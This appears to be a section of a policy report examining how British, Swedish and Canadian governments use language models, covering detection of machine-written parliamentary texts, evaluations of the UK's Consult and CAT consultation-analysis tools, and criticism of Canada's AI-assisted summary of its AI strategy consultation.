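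### Parliamentary and regulatory texts

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to judge whether individual documents were machine-written. They took British and Swedish parliamentary texts from 2014 to 2020, had a model summarise each one, and then had models write a full text from the summary. The classifier gives every word and pair of words a weight, positive if it is more typical of the machine versions and negative if it is more typical of the originals. It adds up the weights in a new text and labels the text machine-written unless the total is negative.

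The researchers applied it to whole texts and then to separate paragraphs, flagging a text if any one of its paragraphs looked machine-written.

| UK year | UK, whole text | UK, any paragraph | Swedish session | Sweden, whole text | Sweden, any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
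| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26 | 6.47% | 9.43% |

The Swedish result is stronger. It covers thousands of motions (proposals by members of parliament), and the whole-text rate rose from almost nothing to 6.47%. None of the texts in either country disclosed the use of a language model.

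The British rise is harder to interpret. The whole-text rate of 2.12% for 2026 represents only about half a dozen documents, given four months of texts at the average pace of about 790 a year. The paragraph rate rose by half between 2021 and 2022, although ChatGPT was available for only the last month of 2022. This suggests that the classifier wrongly flags more texts as official language moves away from its training data, which may also explain some of the later increase. The British texts are also written statements, which ministers use to make announcements to Parliament, so the figures probably reflect drafting in ministries more than drafting by backbenchers. Chalmers University of Technology's press release about the study, *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, nevertheless describes both sets of texts as motions by MPs.

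Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran a commercial detector on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. In the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, documents mentioning AI showed no sign of machine writing up to April 2026. Those from China's internet regulator did, and the detector flagged an average of 13% of each document in 2026. The detector's maker helped fund the study, and there are few independent tests of how well it works in Chinese. The American result is weak evidence about the Department of Transportation's plan, since an aviation rule need not mention AI. It also doesn't rule out AI use at earlier steps, such as summarising the comments.

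### Why the method fails for a single document

In the worked example, 1% of human sentences and 5% of machine sentences contained the telltale word. In a collection of 100,000 sentences, chance would move the estimate of 10% by only about one percentage point. A press release of 20 sentences is far too short for such an estimate, because more than a third of fully machine-written releases of that length would not contain the word, and nearly a fifth of human-written ones would.

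Classifiers like Suvanto and colleagues' do better because they combine evidence from many words, and they do best on long texts. But even a low error rate matters when someone uses the result to accuse a particular author. If the paragraph test's false-alarm rate were still 3.5%, as it was in 2022, the test would be wrong about roughly one in five of the British statements it flagged in 2026.

Politicians have made such accusations on much weaker evidence. In 2025 Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative MP, told the Commons that Labour members were reading out speeches by ChatGPT, citing the phrase "I rise to speak" (The Independent, *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*). Mike Reader, a Labour MP, told PoliticsHome that he and his team play "ChatGPT Bingo" with such phrases. PoliticsHome found that members of both Houses had used "I rise to speak" 601 times so far that year, up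 from 227 in the same period of 2023. Even if chatbots caused the entire increase, more than a third of the 601 uses would have occurred anyway, and some of the rest may have been MPs mocking the phrase.

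## What trials and evaluations found about the quality of the work

Sorting consultation responses is one of the easier policy tasks to test. People already do it by labelling each response, so evaluators can count how often a model applies the same labels. The UK government has tested two of its own tools this way. The results are mostly good, but the design of several tests favoured the tools.

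### How Consult works and how to score it

Consult proposes a list of themes, and officials who know the policy edit it before Consult matches responses to the themes. Teams that work by hand usually draw up their list from a sample of responses, so a model that processes every response is more likely to pick up a point that few people made.

Officials can change a good deal at the editing step. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the tool's first test on a live consultation, Scottish officials replaced a single theme about all legally protected characteristics, such as age and disability, with a theme for each one. They were happy with the final list but found the work exhausting. Each round of edits was as hard as the last, and they felt the list had to be perfect because they couldn't change it after signing it off.

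To score the matching step, evaluators treat a human reviewer's labels as correct. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reviewer assigns themes A and C to a response and Consult assigns only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The evaluators average the F1 scores across responses, so an average of 1 would mean that the tool and the reviewers agreed on every theme for every response.

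### The Scottish consultation

The Scottish consultation asked how to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. It drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Six reviewers split the responses between them and checked the labels Consult had given each one. They left the labels unchanged for 60% of responses, and the average F1 score was 0.76.

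DSIT's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025) announced "nearly identical results". The phrase refers to the ranking of themes by how many people raised them, which Makinson and colleagues consider more important for policy than exact counts. They illustrate the ranking with one of the six questions and published every count for that question.

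| Theme | Consult's count | Added by reviewers | Removed by reviewers | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 16 | 84 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 70 | 18 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 35 | 2 | 142 |
| Seven others combined | 256 | 95 | 44 | 307 |

The top three themes are the same in Consult's count and the reviewers' count but in a different order, although Makinson and colleagues describe them as unchanged. Consult counted 41 more responses for A than for B, while the reviewers counted 79 more for B than for A. An official who relied on Consult would have told the minister that the wrong concern was the most common. On four of the other five questions, one theme moved four or five places between the two rankings, although most themes moved very little.

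Consult was also poor at detecting when a theme was missing from the list. Responses that gave a reason not on the list could be labelled "Other", and Consult used that label 47 times while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given", so the tool had recorded some people as giving no reason when they had given one that wasn't on the list. This could easily happen to the hospital engineer in the imagined file, whose point hardly anyone else made.

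The officials' own edits caused part of this problem. When reviewers rechecked the responses they had marked "Other", they often found that the model's original, longer list of themes had covered them. They had also used "Other" for some generally negative responses, and sometimes by mistake. They advised other departments to trust the model's themes more and change them less.

Staff checked every response because this was Consult's first live use. DSIT said officials would soon use the tool on major consultations without this full check, though they would still review the themes and search the sorted responses on a dashboard.

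### Agreement when reviewers see the tool's labels first

The 60% is probably higher than it would have been if the Scottish reviewers had started with no labels ticked, because they began with Consult's labels already in place. A reviewer who saved every response without reading it would have given the tool a perfect score. The reviewers clearly did more than that, since they made many changes and took longer over long answers. But their median time was 23 seconds a response, and someone unsure about a label may well leave it alone.

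The Department for Work and Pensions ran a much larger test on its consultation about health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. In one phase, two people separately checked each of 17,000 answers and gave identical labels to 65%. In a later phase, one person checked each remaining answer and left Consult's labels unchanged for 73%. The F1 scores were 0.71 between the two reviewers and 0.82 between Consult and a single reviewer. The Incubator concluded that Consult's labels were closer to the reviewers' labels than the reviewers' labels were to each other.

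This is much less impressive than it sounds, because every reviewer started from Consult's labels. Two reviewers who edit the same labels will usually differ more from each other than from Consult, since the difference between them includes both sets of changes. If each independently changed 27% of answers, both would leave the labels unchanged for only 53% of answers. They would agree more with each other than with Consult only if they often made the same corrections.

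Consult's scores on campaign responses differed widely between two rounds of checking. A campaign website had collected answers to three of its own questions, including what losing a disability benefit would mean for the respondent's life. When pairs of reviewers checked these answers, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. When single reviewers checked a further 500 answers to each question, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI took this as a sign that Consult matches and may surpass the usual agreement between people. However, only the earlier round also measured agreement between reviewers, and Consult scored slightly lower than they did in that round.

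An earlier, smaller test compared Consult with people more fairly. Two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided the correct answers. DSIT reports that Consult chose the same themes as the senior adviser 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. DSIT calls Consult comparable to one of the advisers, although even the lower-scoring adviser was eight percentage points ahead. Consult agreed with the senior adviser about 85% of the time on whether a response supported the proposal, which was similar to the two advisers.

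The advisers chose the same themes as each other only 62% of the time, and they made procedural errors in 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place. Consult made no such errors and took three minutes instead of six hours. It ran on GPT-4o, which is now old, so a current model might close the gap with the advisers.

### The water review and the 83% figure

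The government's best-known figures for Consult come from the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry. According to *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. The tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

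These percentages are not directly comparable, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. A fair comparison can be roughly worked out if agreement means identical labels. In that case, the tool agreed with both groups on between 38% and 55% of responses. The minimum is 38% because the 83% and the 55% add up to 138%, so they must overlap on at least 38% of responses, and where the groups agreed with each other, matching one meant matching both. The maximum is 55% because the groups agreed with each other on only 55% of responses.

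Adding the tool's agreement rates with each group counts the responses where it matched both groups twice. With b as the share of those responses:

average agreement with one group = (83% + b) / 2

Since b lies between 38% and 55%, the average is between 60.5% and 69%. On average, Consult agreed with each group more often than the groups agreed with each other, but by 5.5 to 14 percentage points rather than 28. The F1 scores in the same press release also suggest a modest lead, with 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult against each group and 0.74 between the groups. If the groups began with Consult's labels, as the Scottish reviewers did, the test's design would explain part of that lead too.

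Some coverage left out the qualification "one or both groups". MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025) kept it, but Think Digital Partners reported that Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, compared with 55% for two human teams.

The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, more than 96% of which came through four campaigns. One campaign sent 970 responses based on a single template. Water companies, regulators and charities often sent long submissions that didn't follow the questionnaire, and policy experts read these individually. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well Consult would handle long technical submissions. A consultation on AI safety would probably receive its most detailed evidence in that form, from developers and researchers.

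The experts also cannot have checked everything in 22 hours, which is enough time for about 3,400 answers at the Scottish reviewers' median pace. The Commission says it compared the tool with human reviewers on a sample. This is a reasonable way to estimate an error rate, but it leaves most individual errors uncorrected.

### The transport department's tool

The Department for Transport built a separate tool, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Because the institute helped build the tool, the published evaluation is not an outside assessment. It is still more informative than the tests of Consult in one respect, because the evaluators compared CAT both with people who worked separately from it and with people who edited its output.

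CAT uses Google's Gemini models. It goes through the responses several times in different orders, proposes themes each time and merges them into one list. Officials read a random sample of responses and revise the list. Several models then vote on whether each theme applies to each response, and CAT assigns the theme only if a majority agree. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) gives these results:

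| Measure | People worked separately | People edited CAT's output |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that CAT found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for assigning themes | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Raw agreement on whether each theme applied | 93% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Seeing CAT's answers first doesn't account for all of the difference between the columns, because the tests mostly used different consultations and the department improved the tool and upgraded its models during testing. But the department acknowledges that people who edit an existing analysis may stay too close to it, so 0.75 is the safer guide to how often CAT and an independent analyst would agree. Scores also varied widely between questions, from 0.62 to 0.90 when people worked separately.

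The raw agreement of 93% and the F1 score of 0.75 describe the same labels. Raw agreement is higher because it also counts every theme that the tool and the person both left out, and most themes don't apply to most responses. The questions in this test had 15 themes on average. If a response mentions two of them, a tool that assigned no themes would still agree with the reviewer on 13 out of 15, or 87%.

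Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement of 93% and a kappa of 0.71 imply chance agreement of roughly 76%, so CAT achieved about 71% of the possible improvement over chance. When a government reports an agreement rate without saying how many themes there were or how it counted agreement, readers can't tell whether the rate is good.

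CAT looks separately for "golden insights", points that only a few people made but that could matter a lot for policy, and this might have picked up the hospital engineer's submission. Officials kept most of the golden insights it proposed, and the department reports that CAT found 90% of those on the final list. That figure is probably too high, because officials can add a missing point only if they come across it. If five people out of 15,000 make a point, an official who reads 200 random responses has about a one in fifteen chance of seeing it. The benefits test of Consult offers less reassurance about rare points, because the Incubator excluded themes raised in fewer than 5% of responses from its comparison of rankings.

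Officials would save time if CAT could flag which labels to check. The Department for Transport tried to use the probabilities that the models gave their own answers, but these were close to 100% every time, even when reviewers thought the answers were wrong. The department instead gives officials a range around the estimated frequency of each theme. These ranges show how much the figure would vary with a different sample of responses, but they assume that CAT's labels are correct, so a consistent error in labelling one kind of argument would shift the range without widening it.

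CAT's results were also sensitive to small changes in its instructions, which its developers had to rewrite and retest whenever they changed models. A good score for one model is therefore weak evidence that the next will perform well. Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial with New Zealand's business, education and primary industries ministries that used three models to summarise and analyse consultations. Governments would benefit from more trials like this, which can show whether a problem is specific to one model or shared by all those tested.

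### How much time the tools save

For general office assistants, the government has publicised the time saved more than the quality of the work. The press release about the water review cites a trial as evidence that Copilot could save officials two weeks a year. Two working weeks are about 74 hours, nearly twice what HMRC projected per licence. That is more than an hour and a half a week over the working year, well above what most civil servants in the median organisation reported in the People Survey. Both figures could be right, because staff in a trial have the tool and many survey respondents did not. But the trial figure doesn't mean that everyone who receives a licence will save two weeks, since the total depends on which tasks people do.

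Timing only one step can also overstate how much time a tool saves on the whole job. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post from the UK housing ministry (MHCLG), describes PlanAI, a tool that summarises comments on councils' development plans. In its initial trial, the time needed to analyse responses fell from 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes. Five more planning authorities then tried the tool and reported savings of around 90%. But some of them needed two to three weeks to remove personal details, format the data and rerun the tool until the output was usable.

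Greenwich council found that PlanAI had attached some comments to the wrong policies, and some early reports didn't distinguish issues that many people had raised from issues that few had. MHCLG advises councils to treat the output as a very good first draft. In Greater Cambridge, where the tool originated, respondents to a recent consultation could opt out of AI summarising. About 5% did, and staff analysed their responses by hand.

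The Department for Transport estimated that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation and had already saved about 15,000 hours of work. It calculated the hours by assuming that people would otherwise analyse every response carefully, but acknowledges that governments don't always do this for very large consultations. If staff would realistically have read only a sample, the tool saves fewer hours, and the main benefit is that a model reads responses that nobody would otherwise have analysed.

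### Which way the errors point

Consult had an F1 score of 0.76 in Scotland, and CAT scored 0.75 when people worked separately, but the tools mostly made opposite errors. Consult mostly missed points that people had made. Scottish reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, and in the benefits test additions also outnumbered removals, by almost three to one. CAT mostly credited respondents with points that analysts hadn't found in their answers. It found 90% of the themes that the analysts had assigned, but they had chosen only 71% of the themes it assigned. Reviewers in the live tests complained that it sometimes read too much into responses.

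A tool that misses themes makes concerns look less common in a briefing than they are. The effect may be strongest for people who write detailed responses, since the Scottish reviewers made the most changes to the longest answers. Assigning too many themes makes vague responses look like support for specific demands. An agreement rate or an F1 score counts both kinds of error but doesn't show which is more common.

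For policy, it matters even more which opinions the errors favour. In the Scottish example, Consult overcounted theme A and undercounted theme B. Makinson and colleagues replaced the theme names with letters for simplicity, so readers can't tell whether the correction strengthened or weakened the case for strict regulation. If A was a call for a ban and B an objection to the cost of licences, Consult's errors made the public look keener on regulation than it was. Swapping the two themes would reverse that effect without changing the F1 score.

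Evaluators have checked whether the tools treat some groups worse than others. In the benefits test, Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. The Department for Transport found no consistent pattern by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language in three questions answered by people recruited online. However, a tool could be equally accurate for every group and still miss objections to a proposal more often than support for it.

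The data for a better check often exist already. Evaluators could group the themes by what they ask the government to do, such as tighten a rule, loosen it or leave it alone, and compare how often reviewers added and removed labels in each group. A consistent difference between groups in the balance of additions and removals would suggest a slant rather than random error. Ideally, people would label a sample without seeing the tool's answers, because reviewers who start from slanted labels may leave part of the slant in place.

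Majority voting, as in CAT, cannot replace this check. It removes errors that only one model makes, but CAT's models all belong to the same family and may share a slant, in which case most of them would give the same wrong answer. The consultations in these tests were also about cosmetic procedures, benefits, water and transport, so even a full breakdown of the errors could not reveal a slant that appears only when the subject is AI.

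## Two consultations on AI policy, one read by people and one by language models

In 2025 the British and Canadian governments each had roughly 11,500 submissions on AI policy to read. British officials read every one themselves. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, gave its submissions to language models, had people check the results, and used some of the models' text in its published summary.

| | UK: copyright and AI | Canada: national AI strategy |
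|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 | 1 to 31 October 2025 |
| Volume | 11,520 responses | Over 64,600 answers from over 11,300 respondents |
| Form | Four policy options, plus detailed questions | 26 open questions |
| Readers | About eighty officials | Survey software and four language models, with human checks |
| First results | December 2025 | February 2026 |
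| Published counts of opinion | Support for each option | None |

The UK's clearer results were probably due more to the questionnaire than to the officials. British respondents could name the option they preferred, and a computer can count such choices without anyone reading them. Canada asked open questions, such as how to build public trust in AI. Turning the answers into percentages requires first deciding which ones mean the same thing.

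### Eighty officials and a copyright proposal

The UK consultation was about whether AI developers may train their models on books, music and pictures without the owners' permission. The government preferred to allow this unless an owner had opted out. It also offered three alternatives: requiring a licence in every case, allowing training with no opt-out, and leaving the law unchanged.

More than four months after the consultation closed, officials were still evaluating the responses. According to Hersey's *Sifting replies to UK consultation on AI and copyright* (2025), a government spokesperson said officials might not use AI tools because they felt it might not be appropriate. The government did commit to having a person read and analyse every response without AI or any other automated tool.

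According to the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement to Parliament, the Intellectual Property Office formed a taskforce of about eighty of its existing policy officials and analysts. They identified themes for each question, noted whether responses were positive or negative about them, and recorded more complex views, such as support for a particular type of licensing. This let them see which opinions went together. For example, people who wanted licensing often also wanted developers to disclose what they had trained on.

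Each official would have 144 responses to read, which would take about two working weeks at half an hour each. One person would need three and a half years to read them all. This is a significant amount of staff time, but a government could spare it for an important consultation, and more than 3,000 of the responses followed templates, which are quicker to read.

Of those who used the online form, 88% supported licensing in all cases, 7% wanted no change, 3% supported the government's preferred option, and 0.5% supported training with no opt-out. The emailed responses generally leaned the same way. These figures describe the people who replied, many of them individual creators, and not the British public. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two options that would have made training easier.

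The officials who sorted the replies had a stake in the result, because they worked for the Intellectual Property Office, which had helped to publish the consultation, including its preferred option. They nevertheless reported that only 3% agreed with the government. They had little room to soften a total like that with tactful wording, but more room when summarising the free-text answers. The statement gives no figure for how often two officials would have chosen the same theme. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers chose the same theme only 62% of the time, so eighty readers may have differed a good deal despite the consistency checks that the government mentions.

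In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers abandoned their preferred option, citing strong views against it in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and rapid change in the industry. They did not adopt compulsory licensing, the option the 88% wanted, and plan to gather more evidence first.

### How Canada's ministry produced its summary

ISED asked 26 questions in eight areas, from research and talent to security, and the average respondent answered fewer than six. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), which the law firm Baker McKenzie dates to 2 February, describes how ISED analysed the answers. ISED used SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool, to identify keywords, topics and sentiment. It also built what it calls a classification pipeline from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku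 and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and people reviewed the results at several stages.

The ministry used the same approach on 32 reports from its AI Strategy Task Force, a group of experts that Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, had appointed to advise on the strategy. Outside researchers who commented on the method suggested using the experts' reports to help find important minority opinions among the public's answers. This is a sensible precaution against losing points like the hospital engineer's.

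ISED then drafted its summary from the pipeline's output, "with elements paraphrased or taken directly". The ministry mistakenly printed this disclosure twice in a row, with slightly different wording.

Three of the four models came from their makers' smaller and cheaper ranges. Such models are a reasonable choice for labelling 64,600 short answers, but less obviously so for condensing a long expert report. ISED does not say which model did which task, or whether it compared the models' outputs.

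The ministry claims that the method produced "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time", months faster than traditional methods would have allowed. It did publish within about three months of closing the consultation, whereas the UK took more than nine to publish its first figures. But the British government had not decided by July how to read its responses, so it did not spend all of that time reading them. Canada's strategy still came out late, in June 2026, although Solomon had intended to present it by the end of 2025.

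### What a success rate of 90% allows

ISED's main evidence for the quality of the sorting is that the pipeline put answers into the right category at least 90% of the time. So up to 6,460 of the 64,600 answers could have gone into the wrong category. How much this matters depends on which answers were misplaced.

Suppose that the answers fall into ten themes of equal size, with one theme per answer. Each theme then has 6,460 answers, which happens to equal the total number of errors. If the errors are random, each theme loses a tenth of its answers, or 646. The other nine themes lose 646 each as well, and a ninth of each loss comes to the first theme:

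new total = 6,460 − 646 + 9 × (646 / 9) = 6,460

Chance would typically move the total by a few dozen answers, which no minister would notice.

Suppose the pipeline correctly labels every answer in nine themes but puts every answer in the tenth, "strict legal limits on AI", under "responsible governance".

| | Strict legal limits | Responsible governance | Each of the other eight | Success rate |
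|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people wrote | 6,460 | 6,460 | 6,460 | |
| After random errors | about 6,460 | about 6,460 | about 6,460 | 90% |
| After concentrated errors | 0 | 12,920 | 6,460 | 90% |

If the errors were concentrated, the minister would read that nobody had asked for strict limits and that responsible governance was twice as popular as any other subject, even though the success rate would be the same as with random errors.

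Nobody has shown that anything like this happened in Canada, and reviewers would probably notice if a tenth of all answers went missing. Losing a smaller theme would be easier to miss. A pipeline could lose all 646 answers in a theme that makes up 1% of the total and still score 99%. The overall rate therefore can't support the claim of "unbiased reporting", because bias depends on how the errors are distributed across themes. ISED could rule out the problem by publishing a success rate for each theme, along with where the mislabelled answers went.

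The 90% is also hard to interpret. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* (2026) points out that ISED did not explain how it decided what counted as a success. If the reviewers started from the models' labels, as they did in the main tests of Consult, the models' rate of agreement with an independent reader could be well below 90%.

### What the experts' reports lost

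The task force reports are the best check on the summary, because ISED published all 32 in full. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, uploaded them to ChatGPT and to Perplexity, an AI search service, and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist concludes that the ministry consistently softened the experts' advice. The experts argued that Canada does excellent research and then fails to build on it, and some blamed slow government. ISED instead presented the areas as parallel priorities with few trade-offs.

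Perhaps the most important difference Geist found was on regulation. Some experts wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. ISED's account largely left out this dispute.

A human reading supports him on this point. A BetaKit reporter went through all 348 pages and listed the proposals under each author's name. Daniel Debow of Build Canada asked for "clear and lightweight" rules and warned against reviving an AI bill that had failed under the previous government. Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, wanted red lines for the riskiest uses and an independent regulator. Doyin Adeyemi, a student of law and business, wanted "no go areas" modelled on the EU's AI Act. Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* calls for amended laws on online harms and privacy.

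ISED reported widespread support for "streamlined regulatory frameworks that include tiered risk assessments". Debow would welcome "streamlined", and "tiered" is close to what Wells proposed. The two disagree, but the phrase combines their positions, much as "reporting deadline" did in the imagined file. BetaKit avoided this by attributing each position by name.

The summary also obscured an argument about grants. Geist reports that some experts thought grants protected weak firms from competition and that government should buy from Canadian companies instead. BetaKit's reporter found a complaint from James Neufeld, of the company Samdesk, that grants often tie up talent in "zombie" companies. ISED recommends better government purchasing but mentions grants only as one of the investments that the reports support.

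The use of language models may not explain all of this. Geist used them too, including one from OpenAI, which also supplied one of ISED's models, and his summaries kept the disagreements. The difference may come from the instructions, since Geist asked for areas of disagreement, while ISED describes a process for identifying common themes. The human reading matters because a model asked to find disagreements may also exaggerate them.

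The models may instead have reported the disagreements accurately, and officials may have edited them out. Geist calls the published text "government-speak", a style governments used long before chatbots existed. Determining what happened would require comparing the pipeline's output with the published text, and ISED has not disclosed which sentences came from a model.

### Where the calls for regulation went

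In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Teresa Scassa, a colleague of Geist's, identifies a different loss in the summary's section on the public, where the conclusion omits the calls for strict regulation reported in the main text. In the main text, ISED reports that respondents called for "meaningful regulation", strict liability laws and, for generative AI, strict regulation with penalties for companies that break the rules. In the conclusion, ISED instead describes a "general consensus" that public trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification standards, audits and AI literacy programmes. Scassa regards this as a convenient consensus on the direction the government was probably taking anyway.

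She overlooks one mention of strict liability laws, in a sentence about security in ISED's conclusion. Otherwise, the contrast is as she describes it. Errors in sorting the answers cannot explain it, because the calls for strict regulation reached the main text of the published document. The official or model that drafted the conclusion left most of them out.

Geist and Scassa both object to a false consensus, but they found opposite views missing. The account of the experts' reports hid opposition to broad regulation, while the conclusion on the public's answers hid demand for it. A bias in favour of AI companies would probably have hidden only the demand. A tendency to moderate strong views on all sides fits the evidence better, and both a ministry and a language model could have it. Such moderation isn't harmless, because a government that overlooks strong demand for new restrictions will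 leave the law as it is.

The British government said there was "no consensus" on how to meet its objectives, even though 88% of online respondents backed one option. ISED, by contrast, reported a general consensus without publishing a count of respondents' views.

### Counting words in the public's answers

Few people could read all 64,600 public answers, so BetaKit counted keywords. Its staff began with four themes from the government's summary, used a text-analysis tool to find common terms, edited the keyword lists by hand, and then ran a short program to search for the words. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about harms in 34.6%. Economic growth came up in 35% of entries, ethical harms in 32%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%.

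BetaKit concludes from this that Canadians are as concerned about harms as they are excited about economic benefits. The keyword count can't show this, because it includes everyone who mentioned a topic, whatever their opinion of it. Someone who wrote that "ethics rules must not drive away investment" would count towards both benefits and harms.

Some of the words may also have come from ISED's questions. ISED asked how Canadian research could remain "ethically grounded" and what changes the "business enabling environment" needed. People tend to repeat a question's wording when they answer it, and the word families for ethics and environment were both among BetaKit's ten most common. Unless BetaKit excluded phrases such as "business environment", those phrases would have raised its count of environmental harms.

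The overlap between the themes is also surprising. If the 34.6% includes every entry that mentioned either kind of harm, about nine in ten entries on environmental harm must also have mentioned ethical harm.

ISED's summary lists themes in the order of its questionnaire, so a theme's position doesn't show how many people raised it. This weakens BetaKit's suggestion that productivity may matter less to the public than ISED implied, which is based partly on ISED listing AI adoption as its second theme.

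Even so, a rough count is more than ISED provided. Concern about harm was clearly common, but readers of the summary could not tell whether it came from a third of the answers or a twentieth. The omission is strange because once models have sorted every answer into a theme, counting the answers in each theme takes seconds. ISED either had the figures or could easily have produced them.

Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in earlier Canadian consultations, told BetaKit that the report's level of detail did not surprise her, because such reports are meant to give "a flavour" of the discussion. That is a fair defence of a loose summary, but it fits less well with the ministry's claim that its method was thorough and unbiased.

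### What outsiders could and could not check

*Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, by Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, contains the fullest criticism of the method. Attard-Frost notes that ISED did not disclose its prompts, its criteria for classifying answers or its procedures for human review, and did not explain why it needed four models. Respondents could not opt out of having models process their answers, which sometimes included personal stories and details of their jobs. When BetaKit asked the minister's office how the analysis had weighted the responses, a spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data without answering the question.

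Scassa is more generous about disclosure. The ministry admitted to using generative AI and published the public's answers (without names) and the experts' reports, so Geist and BetaKit could test the summary within weeks without filing requests for information. Scassa would like other departments to do the same, and would be astonished if governments had not already used such tools on consultations without admitting it. She worries that a technical account of the method can give the results an "impression of objectivity" they do not deserve.

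Analysts cannot use the published data to correct for who took part. More than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter that criticised the short deadline, the membership of the task force and the wording of the survey. The group behind the letter said it would boycott the consultation, and some signatories later organised their own. Many of the government's sharpest critics may therefore be missing from the answers, and careful reading could not make up for their absence. It is also hard to tell who did reply. According to Global News, just over 3,100 of the 11,300 respondents gave a location.

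The questions, which officials chose before any model processed the answers, also limited what people were likely to discuss. Only three of the 26 came under the heading of safe AI and public trust, while ten were about adopting AI, commercialising it or helping Canadian AI companies to grow.

### Cohere and the final strategy

The Government of Canada (2025) placed Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, in the task force's group on safe AI and public trust. ISED's pipeline also analysed the task force reports, so a Cohere model may have helped to summarise hers, depending on how ISED divided the work among its four models.

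Pineau recommended that Canada "aggressively tackle" negative public opinion of AI, because the country would lose much of its investment if there were a backlash. ISED's nearest equivalent is a sentence recommending public awareness campaigns and educational programmes to "demystify AI operations". Readers would not learn from it that an AI company's executive had asked the government to change the public's mind about AI. The softer wording happens to suit Cohere, but any summary without names would have hidden her role.

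Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the strategy on 4 June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). In his foreword to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Solomon writes that the strategy reflects the voices of those who responded. The table compares some of the requests in ISED's summary with what the strategy offers.

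| Request in ISED's summary | What the strategy offers |
|---|---|
| Attract and keep AI researchers | An increase in funded research chairs from 130 to nearly 200 |
| Computing power under Canadian control | A public supercomputer and support for large data centres |
| AI literacy for everyone | Free entry-level training |
| Certification of trustworthy AI | A Canada Trusted AI Certification programme |
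| Strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties | New privacy and online safety laws, but no law specific to AI |
| Opt-in consent and fair pay for creators | A $50 million programme to help creators use AI |

People who asked for money or training got more of what they wanted than people who asked for limits on AI companies. In *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026), Geist defends the decision not to copy the EU's AI Act, but finds it hard to understand why the government won't require companies to disclose which works they trained on. He describes the certification scheme as voluntary. In February he had expected audits, transparency and risk-based regulation to be key elements of the strategy, so the consensus in ISED's summary poorly predicted what the government would do.

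The government's existing views could explain the outcome, even if the model was unbiased. Solomon began the process by saying that the previous government had "over-indexed" on regulation. BetaKit noted in February that ISED's findings echoed much of what he and Carney had argued for before the consultation.

The same is true of Cohere's prominence. The strategy devotes a page to Cohere and LawZero, a non-profit that researches safe AI, and promises to help Canadian models find customers abroad. It also sets up a $500 million fund that can take stakes in Canadian AI companies. Patrick Pichette, whose firm Inovia Capital invests in Cohere, had openly asked the government to name and support national champions such as Cohere. He was a member of the task force, so he could make his case without relying on a model.

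The strategy mentions the more than 11,000 submissions but does not describe how ISED analysed them, including its use of language models for much of the sorting.

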